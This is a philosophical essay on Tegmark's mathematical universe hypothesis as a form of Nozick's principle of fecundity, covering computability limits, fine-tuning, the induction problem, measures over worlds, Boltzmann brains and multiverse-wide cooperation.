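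In a 1997 paper, *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. A mathematical structure consists of abstract entities and the relations between them. Examples are the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, and the curved spacetime of general relativity. Some structures are complex enough to contain self-aware parts, and on Tegmark's view we are such parts.

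Tegmark reached this proposal by classifying possible theories of everything. If the physical world is completely mathematical, then either all mathematical structures exist physically, or some do, or none do. Our experience rules out the last option. The world might also not be completely mathematical, but Tegmark sets this possibility aside because he thinks accepting it means giving up on prediction. He believes most physicists hold either this view or the view that only some mathematical structures exist physically.

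If only some mathematical structures exist physically, we still need to explain why those exist and others don't. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Why should a structure with that ratio exist physically when one with a ratio of 1,996 does not? Why should there be a world with three dimensions of space and one of time, but none with seventeen and five? Tegmark cites Nozick for this problem, along with the physicists John Wheeler and Steven Weinberg. Unger had made much the same complaint about arbitrariness.

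Tegmark calls his proposal "akin to" Nozick's principle of fecundity, which he takes to mean that all logically acceptable worlds exist. But he thinks "logically acceptable" is too vague, and he claims to put Nozick's idea "on a more rigorous footing". He replaces the phrase with a test from the mathematician David Hilbert, who held that mathematical existence is merely freedom from contradiction. On this test, a structure does not exist if the axioms that define it can be used to prove both a statement and its negation.

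The test rules out some things that sound possible. For example, no world contains a finite number system with four basic operations, each related to the next as addition is to multiplication, because the description of such a system is contradictory. The test therefore improves on "logically acceptable", at least for possibilities that we can state in mathematical terms.

Tegmark also replies to the complaint that so many worlds would be extravagant. A typical number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so specifying it takes infinite information. But a short computer program can generate all such numbers in order. In the same way, he argues, specifying all structures takes less information than specifying most individual structures. This supports the hypothesis that all structures exist over the hypothesis that only some do, but not over the hypothesis that none do.

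### From one structure to all of them

The 1997 paper postulates that all structures exist physically. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) argued for the mathematical part of the view from the premise, which most physicists accept, that there is an external reality completely independent of humans. A complete description of that reality would have to make sense to aliens or supercomputers that lacked our concepts. So it could not rely on words like "particle", whose meaning depends on human understanding. Tegmark calls such words "baggage".

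Tegmark illustrates what remains with the addition of even and odd numbers. Even plus even is even, even plus odd is odd, and odd plus odd is even. If we write 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd", these rules become 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The pattern is the same under either set of labels, and the structure is nothing more than that pattern. If a complete description of reality contains only entities and relations with meaningless labels, it describes a mathematical structure. Tegmark adds that if reality matches a structure exactly, then it *is* that structure, which is the mathematical universe hypothesis.

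One could accept that a complete description of the world would be mathematical and still hold that there is more to the world than what that description captures. Tegmark replies that any further properties would have no observable effects. That is a reason not to look for them, but it doesn't show that there are none.

Even if our universe is a mathematical structure, it does not follow from this by itself that every mathematical structure is a universe. Tegmark thinks it follows because he holds that physical and mathematical existence are the same thing, which is a much stronger claim than that our own universe is mathematical.

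Recent authors often stop at the weaker claim that physical reality is a mathematical structure, which does not require other worlds to exist. *Quantum Field Theory Between Rigor and Pragmatism* (2025) discusses Tegmark's identification of physical reality with mathematical structure but sets aside whether all structures exist. *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025) argues that if a final theory of physics exists and is identical with the reality it describes, then we are mathematical objects.

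The physicist Don Page objected that mathematical structures cannot all exist together because they contradict one another. For instance, one might contain spacetime and another might not. This is no more of a problem for Tegmark than Napoleon's two birthplaces were for Nozick, because each structure is its own world. As Tegmark says, structures do not assert anything, so they can differ without contradicting one another.

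### The restriction to computable structures

Hilbert's test is hard to apply. Kurt Gödel showed that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so we may never be completely certain that even the whole numbers pass. It is also unclear whether a structure is well defined if it contains a function that no computer can calculate. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this of the function that gives 1 if a program will eventually stop on a given input and 0 if it will run forever.

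In 2007 Tegmark suggested that our universe is defined entirely by computations that are guaranteed to finish. He called this the computable universe hypothesis, and he considered limiting the whole collection of worlds to structures defined this way. Each structure would then have a finite description, so there would be no more structures than whole numbers. The collection would not be a computable structure, so it would not be a member of itself. This avoids paradoxes like the one Bertrand Russell found in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

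Tegmark's restriction to computable structures conflicts with nearly every successful theory in physics. These theories use real numbers, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits, so no computation can take one as its input. Tegmark hopes that the continuous quantities in physics are approximations. Physicists already treat air as continuous when they study sound, although it is made of molecules. But nobody has yet found a computable theory that can replace the current ones.

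In Nozick's terms, Tegmark's restriction to computable structures turns full fecundity into limited fecundity. Tegmark admits that this may sound like "a surrender of the philosophical high ground", since he had objected to views on which only some structures exist. He guesses that uncomputable structures are too poorly defined to exist in any sense, in which case the restriction excludes no possibilities. If he is wrong, we can ask why computable structures are favoured over the rest. The restricted principle could not explain this by subsuming itself, since the collection of all computable structures is not computable.

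Tegmark (2026), in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, again asks whether structures with uncomputable functions are well defined, but declines to answer. He also describes the idea that a physical system is a mathematical structure as controversial.

The 2026 paper also changes what counts as one structure. If subtraction is the only operation we have on the integers, we can still recover zero as x − x, and addition as x − ((y − y) − y). The integers with subtraction alone and the integers with zero, addition and subtraction are therefore the same structure by Tegmark's 2007 definition, but two structures by his 2026 definition. This choice of convention is harmless in mathematics, but if every structure is a world, it affects how many worlds there are, and it is hard to believe that reality depends on it.

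*On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe* (2025) finds Tegmark's account of "mathematical structure" unsatisfactory and offers alternatives. One is that physical reality is the whole hierarchy of sets that mathematicians build up from the empty set. The rigorous basis that Tegmark promised for Nozick's principle is therefore still incomplete.

### Whether structures cover every possibility

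Even if we knew exactly what a mathematical structure was, "all structures exist" would probably not mean the same as "all possibilities are realized", because two possibilities might share a structure.

Butterfield argues that even if all pure mathematical structures exist, this has little bearing on which physical universes there are. Physicists never describe an object by a number alone. They say that it has 5 units of energy or 9 units of electric charge. Without the quantity we learn nothing from the number, but quantities like energy and charge are not part of pure mathematics.

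Tegmark could answer that "charge" is baggage, and that being charged is just standing in certain relations to other things. This may be right about charge, but it is less convincing about experience. If two worlds could have exactly the same relations throughout, except that what looks red to people in one looks green to people in the other, then fecundity requires both worlds, while Tegmark has only one. Someone who thinks that all differences between worlds are structural will deny that this is possible, but the requirement that worlds be free of contradiction does not by itself show that they are right.

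Tegmark illustrates what structures leave out with the sentence "God created Adam and Eve". Without its baggage, the sentence means only that there are three things, the first of which is related in some way to the other two. He uses this to show that not everything we can imagine is a mathematical structure. But a world with a creator might still be possible in Nozick's sense, and the three-element structure would not be enough to realize it.

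Tegmark identifies worlds with structures, which has the clear advantage of settling how many copies of each world there are. On his view, two worlds with the same structure are the same world, so there is only one of each. But this also rules out worlds that differ only in what things look like.

| | Nozick's fecundity | Lewis's modal realism | Tegmark's mathematical universe |
|---|---|---|---|
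| What exists | Every possibility, each in its own independent world | All possible worlds, as concretely as ours | All mathematical structures, or all computable ones |
| Reason to believe it | It treats all possibilities alike and might explain its own truth | Worlds help to analyse possibility and other concepts | A reality independent of humans must be a structure, and favouring some structures would be arbitrary |
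| Is there an empty world? | Yes | No | Arguably: the empty set is a structure |
| Offered as an explanation of existence? | Yes, tentatively | No | Mainly of why our world has these laws and not others |

The empty set is a rather weak counterpart to Nozick's empty world. In the 1997 paper, Tegmark counts a structure as physically real if every self-aware part it has perceives itself as living in a real world. The empty set has no parts, so it meets this condition trivially.

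Tegmark's view does suggest an answer to the question of why anything exists. Stephen Hawking asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. Tegmark replies that nothing has to, because mathematical structures exist without being created. If he is right, the proof from the whole number between 25 and 27 can be taken seriously. But showing that a description is free of contradiction normally shows only that something *could* fit it. To conclude that something physically exists, we have to assume that whatever could exist does, which is the claim Nozick wanted to explain.

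## What observers should expect if all possibilities are realized

If every possibility is realized, some worlds permit life, and observers can find themselves only in those. Leslie (1989), in *Universes*, imagines ninety-seven trillion universes of which only three permit life. Living beings could observe only those three, so they would be wrong to treat what they saw as a fair sample. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers need certain conditions to exist. Philosophers call reasoning that accounts for this bias anthropic.

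Some cosmologists use "fecundity" for a different claim, that life arises under many conditions. Nozick's principle could be true even if life needed very special conditions, and the selection effect matters most in that case.

### Fine-tuning and many universes

Many physicists think life needs special conditions. According to Leslie, making the strong nuclear force about 2 per cent stronger might have prevented protons from forming, and making it about 5 per cent weaker would have stopped stars from burning. He expects some such claims to be mistaken, but thinks that together they are weighty evidence that our universe is "fine-tuned" for life.

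The existence of life in our universe still calls for an explanation, even though nobody would be around to wonder about a universe without life. Grover argues this with the case of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of twelve, each firing twelve rounds. The prisoner could not have wondered about his survival if he had died, but he still has good reason to look for an explanation. The selection effect can help explain why we observe a universe with life only if there are many universes.

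Grover therefore adopts a moderate form of fecundity, on which there are many universes of varying character. People already reason this way about planets. Life may be very unlikely to begin on any given planet, but with countless planets, we shouldn't be surprised that it began somewhere. Grover adds that the earth is not especially hospitable, since whole orders of creatures have died out. We would expect this if our surroundings are special only in that observers can exist in them, but it is harder to explain if someone chose them for our benefit.

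This argument supports the existence of many universes, but not of every possible universe. Leslie illustrates this with a car number plate that reads "LOOK 1234 WOW". The plate is no mystery if very many combinations of letters and numbers are on the road, whether or not every possible combination is. Fecundity would explain fine-tuning as well as a large but limited collection of universes does, but it posits far more universes than the evidence requires.

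Similar reasoning is much older than modern cosmology. In 1686, the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle asked why comets travel at steep angles to the plane in which the planets move. He answered that comets in that plane would hit the earth too often for its inhabitants to survive. In *On the First Anthropic Argument in Astrobiology*, Ćirković interprets this argument through Nozick's principle. If planetary systems exist with every arrangement of orbits, intelligent beings will find themselves in the systems where collisions are rare, so the arrangement of ours needs no special explanation.

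Ćirković quotes a passage in which Nozick compares fecundity to an invariance principle in physics. The laws of general relativity have the same form in every coordinate system, so no coordinate system is privileged. Likewise, Nozick says, the principle's description of what is possible is the same in every world, and the world we call actual has "no specially privileged status".

But Fontenelle's argument depends on a much weaker assumption than Nozick's principle. His worlds are planetary systems that share one space and one set of laws, and astronomers can check whether they vary as much as the argument requires. By May 2003 they had found 108 planets around other stars, including giant planets surprisingly close to their suns. Nobody can check this for worlds that have no connection with ours.

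### Why expect order to continue?

The selection effect explains only as much order as observers need. Leslie shows how strict this limit is with a proposal by the physicist Gary Steigman. Steigman suggested that our universe contains more matter than antimatter by chance, and that we observe the excess because we couldn't exist without it. We see about 10⁸⁰ particles of matter, and about 10⁸⁹ photons of the kind left over when matter and antimatter destroy each other. Leslie compares this to tossing 2 × 10⁸⁹ pennies and getting 10⁸⁰ more heads than tails. If observers could exist with even slightly less matter, they should expect to see the smaller amount, because a smaller excess is much more likely.

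As Nozick conceded, our world appears more unified than it needed to be for us to exist. We could presumably have survived in a world where stones occasionally floated upwards, so the selection effect doesn't explain why they never do.

The problem is worse for predictions about the future. Leslie points out that if all possible worlds exist, some of them match ours exactly up to this moment and then fall into disorder, so that "pigs grow wings and cows explode". A dropped stone can fall in only one way that fits the law of gravity, but it could break the law by rising, swerving, hovering or turning into a frog. People in all these worlds have the same memories and scientific evidence as we do. If the predictions of nearly all of them are about to fail, we have no reason to trust ours. Leslie finds this conclusion "horrid enough" to reject any view that leads to it, and his notes name Nozick's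 pages on fecundity among his targets. The conclusion would also undermine the fine-tuning argument for many universes, because that argument relies on physics learned by induction.

Leslie admits that there may be infinitely many orderly worlds and infinitely many disorderly ones, so neither kind need outnumber the other. He instead claims that the disorderly worlds cover a much greater range. That seems plausible, but it requires a way to compare ranges of possible worlds, which the principle of fecundity does not provide.

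David Lewis faced the same objection and, as Leslie reports, replied that everyone who uses induction faces essentially the same problem. This is partly right. Someone who believes in only one world must also admit that countless futures are consistent with the past, and must consider the orderly ones more probable. But for that person, the exploding cows are only a hypothesis. If all possibilities are realized, there really are people with our evidence who are about to see cows explode, and we need a reason to think we are not among them.

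### Weighing the worlds

Tegmark derives two predictions from the hypothesis that all mathematical structures exist. The first is that the structure describing our world is the most typical of those that fit our observations. The second is that our future observations will be the most typical of those that fit our past ones. If Leslie is right that disorderly futures are typical, the second prediction fails every day that the world stays orderly, and each such day is evidence against the hypothesis.

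To say which observations are typical, we need a measure, a rule that gives weights to worlds or observers and so makes some observations more probable than others. Giving every world the same weight doesn't work if there are infinitely many. A reader's example in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, a 2025 blog post, shows why. Suppose you draw two whole numbers at random, with every number equally likely. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so you should be certain that the second will be larger. But if you looked at the second number first, you would be equally certain that the first was larger.

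Unequal weights avoid the paradox. If the first world on a list has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the weights add up to 1. The usual proposal is to give more weight to simpler worlds, meaning those with shorter complete descriptions.

Suppose we write descriptions in bits, each a 0 or a 1, and that a world's weight halves with each additional bit in its shortest description. Take a lawful world whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long. Another world is the same except that gravity fails in one place for one second tomorrow, and specifying this exception takes 20 extra bits. The second world's weight is therefore smaller by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Someone who knew only that she lived in one of these two worlds should put the odds that gravity will hold at about a million to one.

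*WR/Induction failure problem* (Malcolm 2000), a mailing-list reply to Leslie, gives a reason to expect weights of this kind. "WR" stands for "white rabbit", a nickname for a sudden break in the laws of nature. Malcolm supposes that our universe needs m axioms, and that a universe just like it until some law fails needs m + p. He then considers all combinations of axioms up to some larger number. The lawful universe leaves more axioms free to describe other things, so it appears in more of the combinations.

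Each extra bit in a world's description halves the share of strings that begin with that description. Of the 32 strings of five bits, eight begin with 01 and two begin with 1101. If 01 describes the lawful world and 1101 the broken one, the lawful world appears four times as often, because its description is two bits shorter.

The gravity example compares the lawful world with a world where gravity fails in one particular way, but gravity could fail in many ways. If there were 2²⁰ of them, each taking 20 extra bits to describe, the worlds where gravity fails would together have as much weight as the lawful world, and the odds that gravity would hold would be even. To justify induction, a defender has to show that the combined weight of all the worlds where laws fail is small.

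The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. *Highlights From The Comments* notes that one could design a language in which the single bit "1" describes the whole Harry Potter universe, making it one of the simplest universes. This effect has a limit, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so the lengths of descriptions in the two languages never differ by more than a fixed amount. But that amount could be 1,000 bits, which would far outweigh a 20-bit difference between two descriptions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, concedes that there is no neutral programming language and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

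The most basic assumption is that worlds are distributed according to their laws. Leslie counts the many ways events could go, while Malcolm counts the axioms needed to produce them. Malcolm argues that the way the world looks to us is a poor guide to how worlds are distributed, because it reflects what our ancestors had to notice to survive. That is a fair reason to doubt Leslie's way of counting, but it does not show that Malcolm's is correct.

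### Weights and equal treatment

Unequal weights also fit badly with Nozick's aim of treating all possibilities on a par, even if all the worlds are equally real. One can ask why simple worlds have more weight, just as one could ask why nothingness should be the natural state.

A defender could use Malcolm's argument here to explain how equal treatment could produce unequal weights. In the five-bit case, every string counts equally, and the lawful world gets more weight only because more strings contain its description.

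This is the most promising reply, but it doesn't fit the principle of fecundity very well. In Malcolm's argument, the spare axioms mostly describe things unconnected with our universe, and under fecundity such things belong to other independent worlds. Our world together with one of those is not a further possible world, any more than Paris and Tokyo together are a third city. If each possible world counts once, the lawful world and the broken one get equal weight. We could weight them differently only by counting combinations of worlds or counting the same world many times, and Nozick's principle gives no reason to do either.

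Limiting fecundity to orderly worlds would be a more drastic solution. There would be no disorderly worlds, but the principle would openly stop treating all possibilities equally.

### Random brains and the 2025 exchange

In *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander used Tegmark's hypothesis against popular arguments for theism, including one that starts from the fact that the universe is simple enough for us to understand. He replied that the collection of all mathematical objects needs a measure that favours simple ones, so the average conscious being lives in a universe not much more complicated than consciousness requires.

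The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga objected that if all possible universes exist, "Boltzmann brains" would vastly outnumber ordinary observers. These are brains that form by chance when particles in a disordered universe briefly come together in the right way. Such accidents are extremely rare, but so are universes in which life can evolve. Climenhaga argued that most of these brains' experiences would be jumbled. He took the fact that ours are not as evidence against the hypothesis and in favour of God.

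The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that the orderly universe we see might be a chance fluctuation in a much larger disordered one. Leslie objects that a fluctuation the size of one brain, complete with false memories, is far more likely than one the size of a universe, so on Boltzmann's theory you should think you are such a brain. Leslie concludes that a theory of many universes is acceptable only if a universe chosen at random from them is more likely to have the features you seem to see than you are to be mistaken in seeing them.

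Alexander replied to Climenhaga with a calculation. By one estimate, our universe should produce a Boltzmann brain about once every 10⁵⁰⁰ years. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, so we would expect one brain per 10⁴⁹⁰ universes of that age. A universe with ordinary life has at least 10¹⁰ observers, and it would take 10⁵⁰⁰ universes to produce that many brains. If one universe in 10²²⁹ is fine-tuned for life, ordinary observers outnumber the brains by a factor of about 10²⁷¹.

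Alexander calls these numbers "extremely made up", and the calculation has two deeper problems. First, it covers only the early part of a universe's history. If a universe goes on forever after its stars die, the brains eventually outnumber all other observers, which Alexander treats as a separate paradox that arises even for a single universe. Second, the calculation uses our physics to estimate how often brains form. If every possibility is realized, there are worlds where they form every minute, and worlds that consist of one deluded brain and nothing else. We can't infer how much those worlds count from the rate of fluctuation in our universe. Climenhaga's objection then becomes a version of Leslie's, and the answer again depends on the measure.

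Climenhaga doubted that any principled way of favouring simplicity would help. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog went further and argued that weights cannot save induction. Suppose there are infinitely many galaxies, each with ten billion people whose beliefs are accurate and one who is deceived. Deceived people seem rare. But we could move the deceived people from the first 100 trillion galaxies into the first galaxy, the next 100 trillion into the second, and so on. Every galaxy would then have 100 trillion deceived people and only ten billion others, though nobody's beliefs had changed. There are infinitely many people of each kind, and the two infinities are the same size.

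Alexander answered that this reasoning proves too much. In a world of ten billion people, your chance of being the richest should be one in ten billion. But infinitely many such worlds contain as many richest people as other people, so by the same reasoning your chance is either undefined or one in two. If it were one in two for each of ten such titles, including tallest and ugliest, your chance of holding none of them would be 1 in 1,024, yet nearly everyone holds none. So anyone who believes in infinitely many observers, as Bentham's Bulldog does, already needs a measure.

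Alexander is right that Tegmark's view is not the only one that needs weights. But many measures would make it unlikely that you are the richest person in your world, and only some of them would also make it likely that the laws of nature will hold tomorrow. Alexander prefers a measure based on simplicity because people already use simplicity to choose between hypotheses. If there is a pen on your desk, you assume that you left it there, not that the Devil did. But there you are using simplicity to guess which hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis is true in some world, it is less clear what it means for one to have greater weight.

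### Big worlds and distant choices

Some of these problems also arise under weaker hypotheses than Nozick's principle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a universe a "big world" if it is large enough that all possible observations probably occur somewhere in it. An infinite universe with ordinary physics might qualify. If the temperature of space is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero according to one theory and 3.1 according to another, then in a big world both theories imply that somebody measures 2.7, if only through a faulty instrument or a hallucination. A measurement can favour one theory over the other only if we ask how typical it would be under each, so scientists who believe in a big world need a measure too.

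The argument in Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 paper on multiverse-wide cooperation also requires only a reality large enough to contain distant agents whose decisions are correlated with ours without any causal contact. Suppose that you and someone in a remote region reason exactly alike, and each of you can give up one unit of something to provide three for the other. If you give, the other person probably gives too, and you each end up two units ahead, whereas if you refuse, they probably refuse too, and neither of you gains anything. Your choice is evidence of the other person's choice but doesn't cause it. Decision theorists dispute whether such evidence is a good reason to act, and the answer doesn't depend on whether every possibility is realized.

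If every possibility is realized, no choice can change which worlds exist. When you pull a drowning child out of a pond, someone just like you in another world still walks past. But the child in front of you lives because of what you did, and that is normally the reason for doing it. The hypothesis is a bigger problem for someone who wants to improve reality as a whole, since the whole is the same whatever anyone does. It is also a problem for Oesterheld's kind of cooperation, because some of the agents who resemble you will give and others will refuse, whatever you decide. Your decision could still be evidence that most of them give, but "most" has no clear meaning here without a measure.
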